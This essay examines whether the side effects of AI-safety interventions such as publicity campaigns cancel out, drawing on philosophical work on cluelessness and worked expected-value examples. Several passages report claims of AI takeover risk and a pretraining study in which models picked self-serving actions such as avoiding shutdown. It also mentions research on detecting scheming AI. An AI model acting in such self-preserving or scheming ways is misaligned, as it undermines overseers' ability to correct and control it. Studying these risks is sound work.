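# Do the indirect effects of AI-safety work cancel out in expectation?

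## What it means for side effects to cancel out

An AI-safety intervention is any action meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, such as researching how AI systems go wrong, advocacy, regulation or founding an organisation. Interventions also have unintended side effects. They can speed up AI development, make people complacent or change the politics of the subject, and it is often hard to say beforehand whether these effects will do more good or more harm. A common response is to count them as zero. People who do this argue that if nobody can tell whether the side effects are good or bad overall, the good and bad possibilities cancel, so the work can be judged by its intended effect alone. Assessing this argument first requires settling what "cancel" means, because people use the word for several different claims.

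### One intervention and its effects

Publicising the danger is one example. In a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning for instance that AI systems overpower governments and run affairs that humans used to run, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. He also thinks the world should probably slow AI development now, according to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

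The direct effect of an intervention is the change it is meant to bring about. Here, that means roughly that governments and companies take the danger more seriously and slow down or add precautions, which lowers the risk. There is some reason to think publicity can work this way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, cites historical evidence that campaigns can change policy by making people care more about an issue.

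An indirect effect is any consequence other than the intended one. It may be larger than the direct effect and may arrive sooner. Some indirect effects are also second-order effects, meaning they arise from the direct effect or from how people respond to it. For example, if a warning leads to a strict law, and the law drives developers to a country without one, their move is a second-order effect of the warning.

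Publicity about AI danger could plausibly have at least five indirect effects.

*Racing.* A warning that AI is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, and its power is easier to grasp than the reasons for caution. A government that takes in only the point about power has a motive to build the technology before its rivals do. It is hard to tell when this has happened. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave European leaders a stark message about AI's potential to destroy the world, and urged global regulation, at an informal summit in Dublin. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that after the same meeting the president of the European Commission spoke of at least €500 billion of investment that Europe needs for "tech sovereignty". The timing is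 no evidence that Hinton's warning caused anything, because the Commission had appointed an envoy for industrial AI earlier in the year and was already planning large computing centres.

Some people who hear the warning will leave other work to do safety research, or will fund it. This is an indirect effect unless the speaker was trying to recruit them, and it seems to be a good one.

*Distrust and polarisation.* When AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Public opinion about AI may also polarise. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* compares this risk to the climate debate, in which half of the public became substantially more sceptical that humans were changing the climate even as evidence and expert opinion converged. If several uneventful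 years follow a prominent warning, people may remember the warning as foolish and pay less attention to the next one.

Warnings that AI could cause extinction might draw concern away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in an April 2025 paper. According to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, varying how they presented the risks of AI. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings. This side effect therefore looks small, at least in survey responses. The experiments don't show whether legislators and funders, who have limited time and money, also stay concerned about both.

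Language models learn from text that includes what people write about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up bad behaviour from it. They trained several mid-sized models from scratch, changing only the material about AI, and then gave each one thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was what a well-behaved assistant would do, and the other was "misaligned", meaning that it served the AI's own power or survival, for example by avoiding shutdown. On scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety, a model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The filter also removed general talk about AI and fictional AI villains, so we can't attribute the whole gap to safety warnings.

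The direction of this effect was also unstable. When Tice and colleagues added invented documents about misbehaving AIs, the misaligned share rose from 45 to 51 percent. But after they gave all the models the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the model trained on the extra documents misbehaved less often than the one trained without them. Whether the added text looked harmful or helpful therefore depended on the stage at which they measured its effect.

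Any of these effects can be bad without making the whole intervention bad. An intervention backfires when it worsens the thing it was meant to improve, or when it does more harm elsewhere than the good it achieves. For example, publicity would backfire in the first way if it set off a race that raised the risk of takeover, and in the second if it lowered that risk a little but caused greater harm elsewhere.

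Safety work other than publicity can also backfire. *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of recent remarks on backfire, includes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky says that research on detecting AI systems that scheme against their users "seems really nice", but he lists ways it could go wrong. People may get excited about a method that fails and drop another that would have worked. Or the method may work well enough to give them a false sense of security, so they move on too early.

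### Expected value and a worked example

People often compare options with uncertain outcomes by their expected value. To calculate it, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. An even chance of saving ten lives or none has an expected value of five lives saved, even though neither outcome saves exactly five.

The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose a publicity campaign has a certain direct effect worth +10, in whatever unit one likes. It also has a single large side effect. If things go well, the campaign draws in a generation of able researchers, worth +100. If they go badly, it sets off a race, worth −100. Write *p* for the probability of the bad result. The expected value of the campaign is then

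10 + 100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 110 − 200*p*.

| Probability that the side effect is bad | Expected value of the side effect | Expected value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | +10 | +20 |
| 50% | 0 | +10 |
| 52% | −4 | +6 |
| 55% | −10 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −10 |

If the side effect is equally likely to help or harm, its expected value is zero and the campaign is worth its direct effect, +10. If the chance of harm is 55 percent, the expected harm from the side effect cancels the direct effect, and the campaign is worth nothing. At 60 percent, the campaign is worth −10. At 45 percent, it is worth +20, so an estimate that left out the side effect would be half the true value.

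How far the odds can shift toward the bad result before the campaign does net harm depends on the ratio between the two effects. For a direct effect *D* and a side effect of plus or minus *S*, the campaign breaks even when *p*, the probability of the bad result, equals ½ + *D*/(2*S*). With a side effect of 1,000 instead of 100, that point falls to 50.5 percent, so a side effect that large can be ignored only if its odds are almost exactly even. A side effect smaller than the direct effect cannot change the sign of the total at any odds. With a side effect of 8, for example, the campaign would still be worth +2 if the bad result were certain.

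Even odds make the side effects cancel only if the good and bad results are equally large. If the race's effect were −120 and the researchers' still +100, the expected side effect at 50 percent would be −10, and the campaign would again be worth nothing. Most real choices are also between several projects, so a small imbalance can matter by changing which project is best. If the two effects are equally large but the chance of the race is 52 percent, the campaign still has a positive value, but less than that of a rival project worth +8 that it seemed to beat.

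### Three different claims

Somebody who says that the side effects of a campaign "wash out" may mean that, taken together, they are small compared with the direct effect, whether good or bad. This meaning would justify the most, because a person who knew it to be true could ignore side effects both when choosing and when looking back, without considering the odds. Evidence for it has to be about magnitude, such as Hoes and Gilardi's finding that warnings about extinction barely affected concern about present harms. That finding covers only one side effect and leaves the size of the others open.

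The speaker may mean instead that the effects cancel in fact, so that even if the indirect effects are large, the good and bad ones add up to about zero. The campaign would start some racing, for example, but also bring in enough researchers to make up for it. One could then judge a finished campaign by its direct effect, and anyone who knew in advance that the effects would cancel could predict a world better by about 10. This is a strong claim, and having many side effects does not make it true. Someone who wins or loses one pound on each of 100 tosses of a fair coin has expected winnings of zero, but will typically end up about ten pounds ahead or behind. After 10,000 tosses, the typical gap is about a hundred pounds. With more tosses, the *average* result per toss shrinks towards zero, but the total, which is what matters for the state of the world, tends to move further from zero.

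Or the speaker may mean that the effects cancel in expectation, which is to say that the possible indirect effects, each multiplied by its probability, add up to zero. This is the claim in the common argument, and the invented campaign shows how much it differs from the other two. The campaign's side effect is equally likely to be +100 or −100, so it cancels exactly in expectation. But it is ten times the size of the direct effect, so it is not small, and it does not cancel in fact, because the campaign ends at either +110 or −90 rather than +10.

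Cancellation in expectation only allows a person to choose by the direct effect, given what she knows at the time. It gives her no reason to predict that the campaign will turn out well, and in the example she goes ahead with a 50 percent chance of doing serious harm. She also has to recalculate whenever she learns something that changes the odds, since a shift of a few percentage points is enough to change the answer. The claim about size has neither drawback, so it is important not to use evidence for one claim to defend the other.

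Even if nobody can tell whether the side effects are good or bad overall, concluding that the two are equally likely requires a further rule. That rule is usually the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish.

### Whose good counts

The size of the side effects relative to the direct effect depends partly on whose welfare one counts. From the impartial standpoint, a benefit or harm matters equally no matter who receives it or where or when they live. This includes people who will live thousands or millions of years from now and, on many versions, animals and perhaps AI systems. The standpoint is common among people who work on AI safety because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all later generations from existing.

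Lowering the risk has an enormous direct effect when the whole future is at stake, but the side effects grow too, because they act on the same future. Even annoying a few politicians may therefore not be trivial by comparison. A race that makes extinction slightly more likely puts as much at stake as a precaution that makes it slightly less likely. Other side effects concern what the survivors do with the world. In the interviews that *Quotes* collects, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says that having only a few leading AI developers is attractive because they can coordinate more easily and are easier to regulate. But she adds that this leaves an incredibly powerful technology in very few hands, which has a bad historical record. Karnofsky raises the possibility that keeping AI under human control could permanently lock in the crude ideas of present-day humans.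 For someone who counts everyone, these consequences may last as long as the benefit does, so that person has no grounds for reducing the 100 in the example to 1.

The number of things one could be wrong about also grows. The essay *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* disputes DiGiovanni's way of assessing actions by their expected effect on all welfare. But it accepts his points that our picture of the possible outcomes is coarse and incomplete, and that the difficulty grows with the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests one takes into account.

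People with nearer-term aims have fewer side effects to add up. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano told his listeners an AI accident was the most likely cause of their own deaths. A listener who acts on this wants herself and her family to stay alive for the next few decades. She still has to count effects on racing and any false sense of security, since both bear on those decades, but she can leave out the character of a civilisation a million years from now. Someone whose aim is a law requiring safety tests has even fewer effects to count, and can see within a few years whether the legislature passed it and whether companies comply. A scientist who speaks out because she thinks the public has a right to the truth does not base her case on a sum of consequences, though she may still care a good deal about how her audience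 reacts.

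## The argument from symmetry

Anyone who counts everyone's welfare equally has to count an act's effects on people however far in the future they live. But a person choosing what to do can foresee only a small part of those effects. If the rest matter just as much, it is unclear why she should trust a judgement based only on the part she can foresee. This difficulty arises for even the most ordinary acts, so philosophers saw it long before anyone worked on AI safety.

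### Ripples on a pond

One answer is that an act's distant effects are small. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that the further off events are, the more they depend on circumstances that would be the same whatever one did now. In his view, an act's immediate effects are concentrated, while its distant effects are "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart made the claim more confidently in 1973, writing that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

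Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, points out that Moore's remark comes in the middle of a long warning about our ignorance. Moore thought that practical ethics depends on an assumption like this, but that nobody had ever shown it to be true.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), quotes both men in order to disagree with them. Suppose somebody stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys. They delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people do the same to others. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does in life is partly an effect of the help. Many of the differences between what this child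 does and what the other would have done matter more than one safe crossing. The number of people whose existence depends on the act also grows with each generation, so its indirect effects get larger over time.

Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a darker example from James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds because, as Shiller notes, Hitler had something like 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent from Angie's generation, far more than there were people alive. Most people of her time who had any descendants in the twentieth century would therefore have been ancestors of Hitler.

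Shiller nevertheless defends a version of Moore's claim. If many events are matters of genuine chance, he argues, an act leaves open a vast range of possible futures, and later chance events scramble whatever bias it gave them. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack does not make that card any more likely to come up after a fair shuffle. In another example, one coin lands heads 98 percent of the time and a second lands tails 98 percent of the time. Someone tosses one coin until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other, and continues this way for a hundred tosses. The last toss matches the bias of the starting coin just under 51 percent of the time. Richard's mercy may likewise have made Hitler possible without making a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century any more likely.

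Shiller's conclusion is about probabilities, so it doesn't show that distant effects are small. The whim may still have made an enormous difference to what actually happened. Shiller also limits the conclusion to routine acts, which have no clear tendency to start a lasting trend, and accepts that some special acts do. People who work on AI safety hope their work has such a tendency. If chance events don't scramble the lasting good they hope to do, there is no obvious reason to expect chance events to scramble any lasting harm.

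### Why large effects do not cancel in fact

Greaves rejects as false the suggestion that large distant effects might be so numerous that the good and the bad cancel out. Her reason comes from the theory of random walks, which also explains the coin-tossing figures given earlier.

A random walk is a sum of independent steps, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If each step represents one side effect, the sum *S* of *n* steps has an average of zero. Its typical size can be calculated from *S*², which is the sum of the squares of the *n* steps, each equal to 1, and the products of every pair of different steps. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the products average zero and the average of *S*² is exactly *n*. The typical distance of *S* from zero is therefore about √*n*, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

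Now add a direct effect of +10, ten times the size of any single side effect.

| Number of side effects | Typical size of their sum | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50.4% |

With 10,000 side effects, a direct effect of 10 makes the total positive only about 54 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of a positive total, the direct effect would have to be about 128.

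Greaves concludes that judging by foreseeable effects picks the act with the better actual consequences only about half the time. Nobody is justified in being much more than 50 percent confident that helping the old lady will have better consequences, over the whole of history, than walking on.

Real side effects aren't independent of each other, but their dependence is more likely to make cancellation less likely than more likely. If a common cause such as an arms race pushes many effects in the same direction, their sum moves away from zero faster than √*n*. For the effects to cancel, each bad effect would have to make a good one more likely. This may happen occasionally, as when an accident frightens a government into regulating, but it would have to happen in response to most side effects, and on roughly the right scale.

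Very large direct effects do not help either. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2006 that ignorance of the distant future undermines only small-scale acts. Burch-Brown replies that larger acts will tend to have larger hidden consequences as well. In the random walk, if the direct effect and every side effect are a hundred times larger, the chance of a positive total is still 54 percent. Burch-Brown's reply matters more for AI safety than for most things, because an intervention that may affect the whole future of humanity is about as large as an act can be.

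### Why they might still cancel in expectation

Greaves accepts that we are clueless about actual consequences, but she denies that this should trouble anyone making a choice. People have to choose on the information they have, which means choosing by expected value, and she thinks the effects she has been discussing cancel exactly in expectation.

1. Take two acts, helping the old lady (A) and walking on (B). Take any two outcomes that might unforeseeably depend on the choice, such as a world with an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century (E) and a world without one (F).
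2. If the choice decides which outcome occurs, there are two ways to match outcomes to acts. Either A leads to E and B leads to F, or A leads to F and B leads to E.
3. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to the dictator, there is an exact counterpart in which walking on does, and it is precisely as plausible. A reasonable person therefore gives both matchings the same probability, *q*.
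4. Write V(E) and V(F) for the values of the two outcomes. Under one matching, choosing A over B changes the value of the world by V(E) − V(F). Under the other, it changes the value by V(F) − V(E). The contribution to the difference in expected value is *q* × [V(E) − V(F)] + *q* × [V(F) − V(E)], which is zero.
5. The same holds for every other pair of unforeseeable outcomes. All of them together contribute nothing, and the foreseeable effects alone settle which act has the higher expected value.

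The effects cancel whatever their size, so the argument is unaffected by everything in the previous section. Suppose, with invented figures, that the dictator would kill ten million people and that *q* is one in a thousand. Helping the old lady then adds 10,000 expected deaths through one matching and prevents 10,000 through the other. It is enough to estimate the difference the choice makes to the future, without estimating how good either future would be as a whole. This is Greaves's answer to Fred Feldman, who argued in 2006 that expected values are even harder to know than actual ones.

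However, the two probabilities must be exactly equal. As with the publicity campaign, a slight imbalance can outweigh the direct effect. Here, an imbalance of one part in a hundred would mean 100 deaths caused or prevented in expectation. The argument therefore requires perfect symmetry rather than just rough ignorance, so the two stories can differ only in which act goes with which outcome.

Philosophers call this situation simple cluelessness. A person is in it when she does not know what an act's effects will be and has no reason to expect them to favour either option. Greaves counts an effect as "foreseeable" if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is very unlikely after both. A small but definite increase in the chance of an arms race is therefore foreseeable, and her argument does not justify treating it as zero.

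The calculation also gives equal weight to a harm and a benefit of equal size, but many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. If somebody gives double weight to the deaths she causes, the possible dictator counts for 20,000 expected deaths against helping the old lady and only 10,000 in favour. The same applies to nearly everything she might do, because nearly every act has distant effects. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) conclude that ordinary moral constraints on doing harm, combined with the long-run effects of everyday acts, imply that we should try to do as little as possible. They regard this as a problem for the constraints. They think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit others, with a focus on the long term.

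### The principle of indifference

Lenman had already considered and rejected a defence based on expected value. His target was consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. If that view were correct, he argued, we could almost never know what reasons we have for acting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course, applies this argument to Hitler. Starting the Holocaust greatly changed who was later born, so a consequentialist could not tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly.

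Two of Lenman's objections to the expected-value defence are fairly easy to answer. One is that a reason based on a foreseeable benefit, such as saving one life, must be extremely weak because the unforeseeable consequences are so much larger. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, answers that the strength of a reason depends only on the size of the benefit itself, so saving a life matters just as much when other lives are also at stake.

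Lenman also objects to treating an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that nothing important will happen. Chappell agrees that the two situations are very different, but thinks the difference should affect how we feel and how much we want further information, not what we choose. Such information would be useful in the invented publicity campaign, where someone who could find out beforehand whether the side effect would be +100 or −100 would go ahead only in the good case. She would gain 110 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected value of 55 instead of 10. If the side effect were already known to be zero, researching it would be worth nothing. Setting an unknown effect to zero is therefore a poor reason to stop studying it.

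Lenman's more serious objection is to the third step, which gives the two matchings equal probability. The only ground for this is that we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Inferring equal probabilities from that requires the principle of indifference, which Lenman thinks is false. Greaves agrees that she needs some version of it. Without one, she could not criticise someone who was 90 percent sure that helping the old lady would produce the dictator, while admitting to having no reason to think so.

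The principle gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. Either the book is red or it is not, and you have no evidence about which, so the principle gives red a probability of ½. But you can also divide the possibilities into red, green, blue, yellow and any other colour. You have no evidence about which of these it is either, so the principle now gives red a probability of 1/5, which contradicts the first answer.

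With colours, one can reply that neither division is natural. Nothing decides whether turquoise should count as a separate colour from blue and green, so perhaps the principle does not apply. This reply is harder to make about quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a 60-mile drive will take between one and two hours. If all times in that range are equally likely, there is a ½ chance that the drive takes less than an hour and a half, and so that its average speed is above 40 miles per hour. Speed is also a natural way to describe the drive, and the same information puts it between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, the chance of a speed above 40 is 2/3.

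Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that no principle of this kind is true. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that even when the principle gives a consistent answer, adopting it usually means confusing uncertainty with risk. A person faces a risk when she knows the odds, as when she bets on a fair coin. The principle treats a person who knows nothing about the odds as if she knew they were even.

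Greaves thinks that rejecting all reasoning of this kind goes too far. If you know only that somebody is about to toss a coin with a head and a tail, any probability of heads other than ½ seems unacceptably arbitrary. Medicine relies on similar reasoning. To work out from a trial how likely a drug is to help, a statistician has to start with probabilities from before the trial, and the usual choice is a "flat" starting point that favours no answer. Somebody who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice. Greaves thinks the book example refutes only the fully general form of the principle, and that some restricted version must be true. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state it, but she thinks we can recognise clear cases, including that of the old lady.

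This seems right about the old lady. The difficulty with the book was choosing between rival ways of dividing the possibilities. The two dictator stories don't present that choice, because swapping the two acts turns each story into the other, and any finer division of one divides the other in the same way. It is hard to avoid assigning equal probabilities when such a swap leaves the evidence unchanged, but if the swap changes the evidence, the restricted principle does not apply and Lenman's objection applies again.

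Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is sceptical of Greaves's use of the principle even in simple cases. He also denies that there is any truth about which child would have been born if you had gone to the pub instead of helping the old lady, so he would not accept the "matchings" in the form she gives them. But he reaches a similar conclusion from facts about chance. Arriving at the pub a fraction of a second later may change which people are born, but it makes almost no difference to the chance that future generations include another Hitler. If the chance is *p* after one act and *r* after the other, the difference in expected value is (*p* − *r*) × [V(E) − V(F)], which is zero when the chances are equal.

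Hájek's approach also allows for acts that shift the odds. He compares them to dropping many balls down a Galton board, a vertical board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but the balls pile up in a bell shape beneath the point of release, and moving that point to the left moves the whole bell left. He thinks we can know in this way that giving to Oxfam has better expected consequences than going on a killing spree, though he admits that many cases are harder. To know which way the bell moves, we need to know something about how the act works.

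Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle has no independent justification but argues that practical reasoning is impossible without it. Every decision has unforeseeable consequences, and any sensible person planning a journey or choosing a school treats them as cancelling out. On her account, giving up the principle would therefore mean giving up practical rationality, and consequentialists would be no worse off than anyone else. She compares her view to P. F. Strawson's view of induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Strawson thought that no further argument could justify induction, because relying on it is part of being reasonable. Mason's argument is a good reason to think that some principle of this kind is legitimate, but it does little to settle which cases the principle covers, because a person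 can plan a journey while doubting that a new law's effects on geopolitics sum to zero.

Chappell tries to do without the principle. Saving a child has a visible benefit of one life. He says that if we have no idea what the invisible consequences are, they give us no reason either way, and the sceptic has the burden of explaining why the estimate should be anything other than one life saved. This may be a sensible rule for making decisions. But estimating the *total* expected value as one life saved assumes that the expected value of everything else is zero, which is what the principle was supposed to establish.

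Burch-Brown replies to Lenman that even if we can't predict what a single act will lead to, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and we can adopt strategies based on those patterns. The random walk illustrates how this could work. Suppose people perform the same sort of act *N* times. Each act has a direct effect of +10 and side effects that typically sum to 100 in either direction, independently of the others. The direct effects add up to 10*N*, while the side effects typically add up to only 100√*N*. After 100 acts, both figures are 1,000, and the chance that the total is positive is 84 percent, up from 54 percent for a single act. After 400 acts it is about 98 percent, so a policy of helping people across roads is much more likely to do good on balance than any single instance of it.

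The reply has two limits that matter for AI safety. First, repetition brings the average result closer to its expected value, whatever that is, so the law of large numbers does not imply that side effects average zero. If they averaged −15 per act, repetition would make harm nearly certain. Second, the acts have to be numerous and reasonably independent. Burch-Brown notes that it is difficult to specify when small influences cancel out, though they evidently do in the case of dice and the climate. AI-safety interventions are few by comparison, and they act on the same handful of companies and governments. If one race between two countries spoils the results of a hundred projects, those projects are closer to one independent trial than to a hundred.

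### Carrying the argument over to AI safety

Several people have made remarks similar to the argument about old ladies and bandits when discussing how to do good on a large scale, including in AI safety. They differ in how much they claim.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares its title with Greaves's paper, collects statements of this kind to dispute them. One is from William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. MacAskill says he is "pretty happy with the standard Bayesian response". Bayesians represent their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. In his account, any act has a large chance of doing harm through strange butterfly effects, but this cancels against the chance that it will do even more good than expected, so one can go back to looking at what one can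 estimate.

DiGiovanni lists the remark as a defence of the view that all the consequences we are unaware of cancel in expectation. But in the passage he quotes, MacAskill is talking only about how our acts change who is born over the coming thousands of years. That is a case of simple cluelessness, and Greaves's argument supports MacAskill there. The remark does not imply that a safety campaign's effect on an arms race also cancels.

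The other statement is from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation. He discusses how to estimate the probability of an event when "black swans", important developments nobody foresaw, may intervene. If he has no idea what they will look like and no reason to believe that they make the event more or less likely, he keeps his probability the same but changes how much he expects it to move in future. For instance, he might put the event at 20 percent and think later surprises are equally likely to move his estimate to 10 or 30 percent. His estimate is still 20 percent, but he should be ready to revise it and avoid commitments that he could not undo.

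Soares was speaking about a belief, and DiGiovanni applies the reasoning to choices between actions. The extension is natural enough, but it still requires that we have no reason to think surprises will favour one side. DiGiovanni denies that we meet this condition, because he thinks each new consideration we discover is evidence about those we have yet to discover.

A more direct application to AI safety is MichaelStJules's *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (2021), a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He worried that by making human extinction less likely, safety work might increase the risk of something worse. He reasoned that some futures in which AI wipes us out would contain very little suffering, because the AI would have no interest in conscious beings. A future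 in which humans survive, or in which AI systems care about something close to human values, could contain far more minds and therefore far more potential for suffering.

The commenter steve2152, who declared a conflict of interest, thought the net effect of safety work was probably good. He compared designing an AI's goals to throwing darts. The bullseye is a very good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and a dart that misses the board scores zero, because an AI with random goals would have no use for suffering minds. If safety work only turned misses into hits somewhere on the board, it could do harm. But he expected developers to hit the board anyway, since everyone wants an AI that does roughly what they intend, so better aim would bring the dart closer to the bullseye. MichaelStJules was not convinced that getting closer to the bullseye would reduce the risk of a terrible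 outcome even then.

Later in the exchange, steve2152 argued more generally that if a project directly reduces an important known risk, and all one can say about its further effects is that the world is complicated, one should go ahead. He compared this to a firefighter aiming a hose at a burning wall, who would not stop just because he can't tell what might happen if the wall gets wet. He added that people still have to try hard to think of specific dangers, and should drop a project if they find a downside as clear and strong as the upside.

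The comparison is persuasive in large part because of what we know about fires. Fire brigades have put water on burning buildings for centuries, and water nearly always damages a wall less than fire does. This is evidence that the side effects are small, not that large ones cancel. Firefighters have also learned exceptions, such as that water spreads burning oil, and nobody who knew this would assume that the side effects of water on a kitchen fire cancel out. We have no comparable experience with AI safety. If AI-safety work is like putting water on a burning wall, the reason must be that nobody can point to a specific and serious way for it to backfire.

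MichaelStJules replied the same day that his case was not like the firefighter's. He agreed with steve2152 that cluelessness gets its force from having a strong story on each side, and he thought he had described exactly that, with one definite mechanism by which safety work could reduce vast suffering and another by which it could increase it. Swapping "do the work" and "don't do the work" does not turn either mechanism into the other, so they are not mirror images. Most of the side effects of publicity described earlier are also asymmetric. For example, a warning may start a race by advertising AI's power, and there is no equally plausible story in which saying nothing starts one in that way. Greaves uses "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, and she does not think any version of the principle of indifference applies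 to them.

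## When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves defines complex cluelessness by three conditions on a choice between two acts, A and B.

1. There is some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of B.
2. There is also some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of B would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of A.
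3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

The word "systematically" covers effects that one would expect from most acts of the same kind. It excludes freak events, such as a delay at a crossing that leads to a dictator. "Unforeseeable" is slightly misleading, since people can usually describe these systematic effects in outline. They can't foresee how large the effects will be, or whether the effects taken together will do more good than harm.

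### A campaign with side effects in both directions

There are definite reasons to expect a campaign to publicise the danger from AI to have good side effects, compared with doing nothing. The researchers it draws in may stay in the field for decades and solve problems that nobody foresaw when they joined. Legislators who already know the arguments may also act faster after a serious accident.

There are equally definite reasons to expect bad indirect effects. A warning about AI may encourage a race to build it. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, adds that drawing attention to a neglected danger can alert malicious people to ways of doing large-scale harm. None of these effects, good or bad, requires a coincidence, and almost any successful campaign of this kind would probably have some of each.

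The third condition holds too. Suppose the campaign brings in 500 researchers and makes a race begin a year earlier. To compare the two effects, one would have to know how much 500 researchers lower the risk and how much losing a year raises it. These amounts also depend on each other. An extra year is worth more if there are many researchers to use it, and researchers achieve less if a race leaves no time to apply their results.

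The argument from symmetry doesn't apply when there are different reasons on each side. Greaves shows why by contrasting two kinds of uncertainty. Moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, but so might keeping it still, and the two stories are otherwise alike. The arguments that the world has too many people, however, cite different facts and rely on different theories from the arguments that it has too few.

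Greaves argues that having inconclusive arguments on both sides doesn't make the campaign's side effects symmetrical, because this more abstract symmetry disappears once one looks at what the arguments are. She also thinks no plausible principle requires people to give a claim and its denial equal probability whenever the arguments are inconclusive. For example, a juror who finds both the prosecution and the defence unconvincing doesn't have to think the defendant is exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty.

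Choices of this kind are common, and Greaves's examples include going to war, raising taxes to pay for schools, having children and giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress, which she takes as a sign that her three conditions may not fully explain why cluelessness troubles people who give to charity. But a government's ability to decide calmly whether to go to war is no evidence that the war's side effects cancel out.

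### Accidents and tendencies

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is therefore more of a problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, side effects may not cancel in expectation even in the case of the old lady at the crossing.

Friederich wants to keep the distinction, but it can blur. He observes that helping the old lady makes it more likely that within five years you will have become her friend, met her children or fallen in love with her son. The probabilities of later events therefore depend on whether you help, but the calculation that gave zero required them to be exactly the same either way.

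He proposes a looser definition, on which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the other's. He then suggests that the distinction usually corresponds to a difference in how an act would cause its effects. A causal link is *insensitive* if it would survive many changes in the circumstances. For example, pressing a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. A link is *sensitive* if small changes would break it. Suppose that helping the old lady alters the traffic, two strangers meet as a result, and they later have a son called Max. The help was a cause of Max's existence, but only because a vast number of other things also happened exactly as they did.

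Friederich thinks sensitive effects don't matter much ethically, because countless other people on the road that day equally count as causes of Max's existence, and if everyone were responsible for such effects, everyone would be responsible for nearly everything. This is a reason to disregard those effects, but it doesn't show that they sum to zero. Someone who judges acts by the expected value of all their consequences still needs to know the sum. For her, "no reason to think them substantially better" is weaker than "exactly equal", so Friederich's definition doesn't fully resolve the worry about exact equality.

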